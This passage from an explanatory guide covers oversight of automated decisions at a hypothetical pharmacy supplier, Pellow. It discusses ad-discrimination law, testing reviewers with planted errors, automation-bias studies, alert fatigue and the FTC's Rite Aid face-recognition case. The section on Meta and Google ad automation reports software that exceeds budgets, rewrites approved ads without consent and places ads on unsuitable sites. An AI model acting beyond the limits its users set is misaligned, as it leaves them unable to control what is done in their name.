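The United States has no single equivalent. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, pharmacies and insurers but not most apps or advertisers, so the FTC relied on other rules in its cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further by covering health information that a company infers, requiring consent for many uses, and letting individuals sue. A federal rule revised in 2025 requires online services to get separate parental consent before giving data about children under 13 to other companies for targeted advertising.

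US civil rights laws also restrict advertising for housing, jobs and credit. In 2016, ProPublica's reporters showed that they could hide a housing advertisement from Black, Hispanic and Asian-American Facebook users. Facebook built a system to block such advertisements, but the reporters got similar ones approved a year later. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code.

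Removing those options doesn't guarantee a balanced audience. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook with the same neutral targeting. The audience was about 90% male for lumber jobs and about 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, because Facebook's software had shown each advertisement to the people it predicted would respond. In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a federal housing case by agreeing to build a system that reduces such differences.

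If Pellow advertises for warehouse staff, its reviewer has to compare the people who saw the advertisement with the people who could have seen it, even if the reviewer approved a neutral audience beforehand.

### How much of a campaign Meta and Google automate

By 2025, Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max could choose the viewers, placements and bids for an entire campaign. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let advertisers fully automate their advertising by the end of 2026. A company would supply a product picture and a budget, and Meta's software would create the advertisement and choose who should see it. In October 2025, Meta said advertisers were spending more than $60 billion a year through its fully automated tools, about 30% of its advertising revenue at the time.

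Advertisers keep some controls, but several settings that look like limits are only suggestions.

| Setting in 2025 | Meta Advantage+ | Google Performance Max |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Limit | Limit |
| **Interests** | Suggestion | Suggestion |
| **Age** | Minimum age is a limit; a narrower range is a suggestion | Advertisers can exclude age groups |
| **Daily budget** | Software can exceed it by up to 75% on some days | Software can spend up to double on some days |

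Both companies balance out daily overspending, Meta over a week and Google over a month. That protects a company that advertises all year better than one that advertises only during an outbreak. If Pellow set a daily budget of $1,000 on Google and stopped the campaign after three days, it could spend $6,000 instead of $3,000. Its manager should set a total budget for the whole campaign wherever the platform allows.

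Automatic changes to an advertisement are a particular problem for a medicine. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta's software had replaced a successful advertisement from the menswear company True Classic with an AI-generated picture of a cheerful grandmother. This is embarrassing for a clothes shop, but if software changed "relieves symptoms" to "cures colds", Pellow would be making a false medical claim that nobody had approved. Pellow should switch off automatic text and pictures and check regularly that they are still off.

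Automated placement can put advertisements on sites that the advertiser would have refused. In November 2023, the research company Adalytics reported that Google's network of partner sites had carried search advertisements on pornographic websites and on sites under US sanctions. Performance Max customers could not opt out of the network. Google disputed the report but temporarily let these customers opt out.

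Software can also waste money without exceeding its budget. The Verge reported that on 14 February 2024, Advantage+ spent about three-quarters of two companies' daily budgets within a few hours. It paid roughly ten times the usual price per advertisement and produced almost no sales. Meta said it had fixed some technical problems. A daily cap would not have raised an alert, because neither company had reached it. Pellow should set a separate alert for an unusual price or unusually fast spending, and send it to someone with the authority to pause the campaign at once.

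## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong alerts

Pellow's planner approves 98% of the orders the software proposes. That rate is not evidence that the software is accurate or that she checks the orders properly. The two companies in this table each review 1,000 orders a month and approve 98% of them.

| | Good software, careful reviewer | Poor software, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong orders proposed** | 20 | 150 |
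| **Wrong orders rejected** | 18 | 15 |
| **Good orders rejected** | 2 | 5 |
| **Orders approved** | 980 | 980 |
| **Wrong orders approved** | 2 | 135 |

The careful reviewer catches 90% of the wrong orders, while the careless one catches 10%. The same doubt about how carefully people review applies to VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about how independently the officers judged.

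### Planting errors in the queue

A company can measure what share of wrong alerts a reviewer catches by adding alerts it knows to be wrong to her queue. Airports test luggage screeners this way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed them.

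Suppose Pellow plants 50 wrong orders over a few months and the planner catches 38 of them, or 76%. With so few tests, luck could have raised or lowered her score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is:

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.06

Two standard errors either side of 76% gives a range of about 64% to 88%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 63% to 86%. If Pellow planted 200 errors and she caught 152, the range would narrow to between 70% and 81%.

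Even the wider range is enough for some decisions. When a wrong order costs $3,000, review pays for itself if she catches at least a third of the wrong orders, and the whole range is well above that. Reviewing every order loses money when a wrong order costs $500, even if she catches every mistake.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If Pellow tests the planner only with orders for a million bottles, she will catch every one and may still miss an order that counts a promotion twice. Pellow can copy its own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. Its purchasing software should block every planted order, even if she approves it, and keep it out of the data for the next forecast. The planner should know that Pellow runs tests, but not which orders are planted. Pellow also has to count how many good orders she blocks, since a planner who rejected everything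 would catch every planted error.

Safety tests need more care. Pellow could plant a set of serious complaints with a low risk score, but it should tell the reviewer that they are invented before she phones a family or calls a meeting of the recall committee. To test whether she catches problems that raise no alert, Pellow can ask a pharmacist to phone her with a worrying report while her screen shows nothing.

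The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar test in its *Human review* guidance. In these "mystery shopping" exercises, companies give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO also expects companies to document the sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. Setting the target in advance makes it harder for a manager to decide afterwards that a score such as 76% was good enough.

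### Second reviews and time per decision

Planted errors cover only the mistakes someone thought of. A blind second review can find others. A second planner checks a random sample of orders without knowing what the first one decided, so the first decision can't influence hers.

Suppose the first planner finds 30 wrong orders in the sample, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first planner found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests she catches 75% of wrong orders. If her 30 are three-quarters of the total, the sample contains about 40 wrong orders. Together the planners found 36, so they both missed about 4.

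This estimate assumes that the two planners make their mistakes independently, but both see the same recommendation and may miss the same errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestions may overstate the quality of their work. The true number of missed errors is therefore probably higher than 4.

Time per decision is easy to record but harder to interpret. An experienced planner may need only 20 seconds for a familiar product, and a careless one may leave an order open during lunch. But if checking an order requires opening two delivery records, a planner who usually approves orders within three seconds isn't opening them. Pellow can also see whether a planner's catch rate falls late in the day or when the queue is long.

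### Judging an override without seeing the alternative

When the planner changes an order, Pellow sees the result of her version but not what the software's version would have earned. Comparing the orders she changed with those she left alone doesn't help, because she tends to change the difficult ones. Those orders could do worse than the others even if every change improved them.

A random hold-out avoids this problem. In a randomly chosen half of the cases where the planner wants to change an order, the software places its original order anyway. Pellow then compares the average profit of the two groups. Zalando did something similar when it blocked its managers' price changes.

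A small company may not have enough overrides for this method. Suppose the planner changes 20 orders a month and her versions earn $30 more per order on average. If profit per order has a standard deviation of $200, the 95% range for the true difference after a year is −$21 to $81, so her changes might be losing money. Narrowing the range to between $10 and $50 would take more than six years.

Pellow can instead simulate both versions on past data, using the sales that followed to calculate what each would have earned. The simulation has to cover several weeks after each order, because surplus bottles reduce the next order. It also needs an estimate of demand for the days when shelves were empty. If it leaves out a cost that the planner considered, such as the work of unpacking a delivery, it will score a good override as bad. A few months of random hold-outs on cheap orders could reveal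 a large error of this kind.

Pellow shouldn't use random hold-outs for safety decisions, because it would have to sell batches that its reviewer considered dangerous. It can learn the outcome more safely by having a laboratory test the batches she held and a random sample of those whose alerts she dismissed.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

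A time limit on half of the images didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. The study is small and covers a single task, but its participants were the kind of people who would use such a system at work.

Other experiments have found larger effects. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy was 82% with right suggestions and about 46% with wrong ones. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists.

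People who are better at resisting wrong advice aren't necessarily better at using correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in only 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public, but their background did not seem to similarly reduce their reluctance to follow correct advice.

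Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to enter the correct figure themselves after flagging an error. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Most participants were probably not specialists, but Pellow can easily apply the main lesson by making an order as quick to reject as to approve.

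Pellow can't assume that its own reviewers will follow wrong advice 4%, 7% or 9% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Too many alerts and too few real problems

Much of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals and clinics. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't prove inattention any more than a high approval rate does. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found stronger evidence in a study of 112 primary-care clinicians, who became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

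People also miss more problems when problems are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to answering "no". In their experiment, the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. An undo button is therefore a simple precaution for Pellow, although it only helps if the planner notices her mistake. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that several other remedies failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert afterwards.

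Planted errors may have a similar benefit. If 20 of Pellow's 1,000 monthly orders are wrong, planting another 20 nearly doubles the share of errors in the queue. This could keep the planner more alert, but her test score may then overstate how many errors she would catch in a month without tests.

### When adding a person makes decisions worse

Even an attentive reviewer can make decisions worse if the software is better at the task than she is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

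The combination of a person and an AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.39. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study.

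| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who is bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, may reject the AI's correct answers along with its wrong ones.

The results varied widely around the average. In the inventory game by Baek and colleagues, for example, people improved on the AI's orders. Many of the tasks also had little in common with running a business, and the measures used don't necessarily reflect how serious each error is. A safety reviewer who wrongly holds several good batches but stops one that would have injured children may lower overall accuracy and still be worth employing.

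Pellow should therefore test the planner without the software, the software without the planner, and the two together on the same past orders. If the software alone does best, the planner should stop adjusting its forecasts and check things it has no data on, such as whether a delivery has arrived. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing tasks in this way, but only three of the experiments they found tested it. The average result was positive but could have been due to chance.

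### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. The alerts were about customers rather than products, but staff, like Pellow's reviewers, had to decide whether each one was right before acting.

The FTC (2023) sued Rite Aid over its use of a facial recognition system. According to the complaint, the company compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and sent any match to employees' phones. Most entries included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The system produced thousands of false matches. After one, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

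Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy before using it, and it didn't measure the false alarm rate during a pilot in a few stores. The contract with its first vendor disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy. When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again neither asked for nor received evidence that the system was accurate.

Many of the watchlist pictures were blurry, badly lit or taken from the wrong angle, which broke Rite Aid's own rules on image quality. In five days, one watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. A rule that flagged any entry matched in distant cities on the same day would have exposed many false matches without anyone looking at a picture.

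Staff were poorly prepared to catch the errors. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company rarely checked that anyone received it. The training materials barely mentioned false matches and didn't teach people how to compare faces. Alerts usually left out the system's confidence score. In one case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because the system had matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

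Rite Aid required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded none for about two-thirds of alerts, so the company couldn't calculate its false-alarm rate. It also kept bad entries active. One picture from the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and in each case they marked the alert as a bad match.

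The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Before Rite Aid uses any other automated security system that identifies or analyses customers by physical or behavioural traits, it must test the system under realistic conditions, and it must repeat the test every year. It must also train operators annually, including on automation bias, and record whether each alert was wrong and how staff responded. At least once a month, it must remove any sample linked to two or more errors.

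Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid no fine, and an FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. The order's rules on testing, training and records bind only Rite Aid, but Pellow could use them for any alert that a person has to judge.

### Which remedies help reviewers

The most direct way to reduce alert fatigue is to send fewer alerts. In 2014, Boston Medical Center reported that it had cut audible heart-monitor alarms on one unit by 89%, partly by silencing alarms that nurses didn't need to act on. The project had no comparison group, so it is stronger evidence that a hospital can remove most of its alarms than that doing so helps nurses catch more emergencies. Pellow should remove duplicates and alerts that never lead to action before it raises a safety threshold, because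 a higher threshold can hide real problems.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation has better experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, lists this among the methods that reduce people's over-reliance. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such methods worked better than simple explanations, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The EDPS recommends the approach for tasks that aren't urgent.

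Recording the first judgement also shows how strongly the software influences the reviewer. Rosbach and colleagues describe a common measure, the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (software's estimate − first estimate)

If Pellow's planner expects sales of 6,000 bottles, sees a forecast of 9,000 and settles on 7,500, she has moved 1,500 bottles towards a forecast that was 3,000 away, so the weight is 1,500 / 3,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Pellow can compare the planner's average weight on planted errors with her average on correct forecasts. If both are 0.5, she isn't distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones.

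The evidence on explanations is mixed. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

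Pellow should therefore show, beside the forecast, facts that the planner can verify, such as the last four weeks of sales and the status of each delivery. A paragraph explaining why the forecast is reasonable may only make it more persuasive. Evidence is also of little use to reviewers who can't interpret it. Rite Aid's alerts generally showed both pictures, but nobody had taught the staff how to compare them.

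The ICO expects companies to log why reviewers override an AI system, and Pellow needs those reasons to learn which overrides help. But if reviewers must explain only their rejections, approving is easier, and the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that people will then accept more errors. Pellow could offer a short list of reasons and also ask for one after some approvals.

There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. The EDPS presents legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to limit how long auditors or review panels serve, so that they don't become too close to the people they supervise. But the GM ignition case stalled partly because a screener left and nobody took over his work. Pellow could have reviewers swap a small sample of cases every week while keeping one person responsible for each open safety case.

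The argument for protecting people who refuse a recommendation is based mainly on failures such as Poland's job-seeker system, where some managers discouraged overrides. The EDPS also advises companies to investigate why a system produced too many alerts to handle before they blame the person who missed one. Likewise, a reviewer who misses planted errors in a test may need training or a shorter queue, and Pellow should try both before replacing her.

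### Whether to improve the software instead

A manager could object that testing reviewers costs more than improving the software, which would prevent the errors. The EDPS supports part of this argument, warning companies not to use human oversight as an excuse for deploying a defective system.

For Pellow's stock orders, however, the test is cheap. At ten minutes each, 50 planted orders take the planner about eight hours and cost $500. Preparing them might cost another $1,000. If she catches 76% of the 20 wrong orders each month, about five get through and cost Pellow $14,400 a month. Halving the software's errors or raising her catch rate to 88% would each save $7,200 a month, so Pellow can choose whichever is cheaper.

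Without the test, Pellow wouldn't know how much either improvement was worth. If she caught only 10% of the wrong orders, 18 would get through each month and cost $54,000. Halving the software's errors would then save $27,000 a month, so a poor test result can be a strong reason to spend money on the software.

The objection is stronger when a wrong order costs only $500, because reviewing every order then loses money anyway. It is weakest for recalls, because a company with few defective batches has little data for improving or testing its software.

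Safety tests are also slower, since a reviewer may need several hours to investigate a realistic set of complaints. Pellow might complete six tests a year. If she caught five, the 95% range for her catch rate would be 44% to 97%, which is too wide to show whether she was good at the job. But the test she missed could still reveal a specific fault, such as complaints filed under the wrong heading or a deputy who couldn't place a hold on a Sunday.
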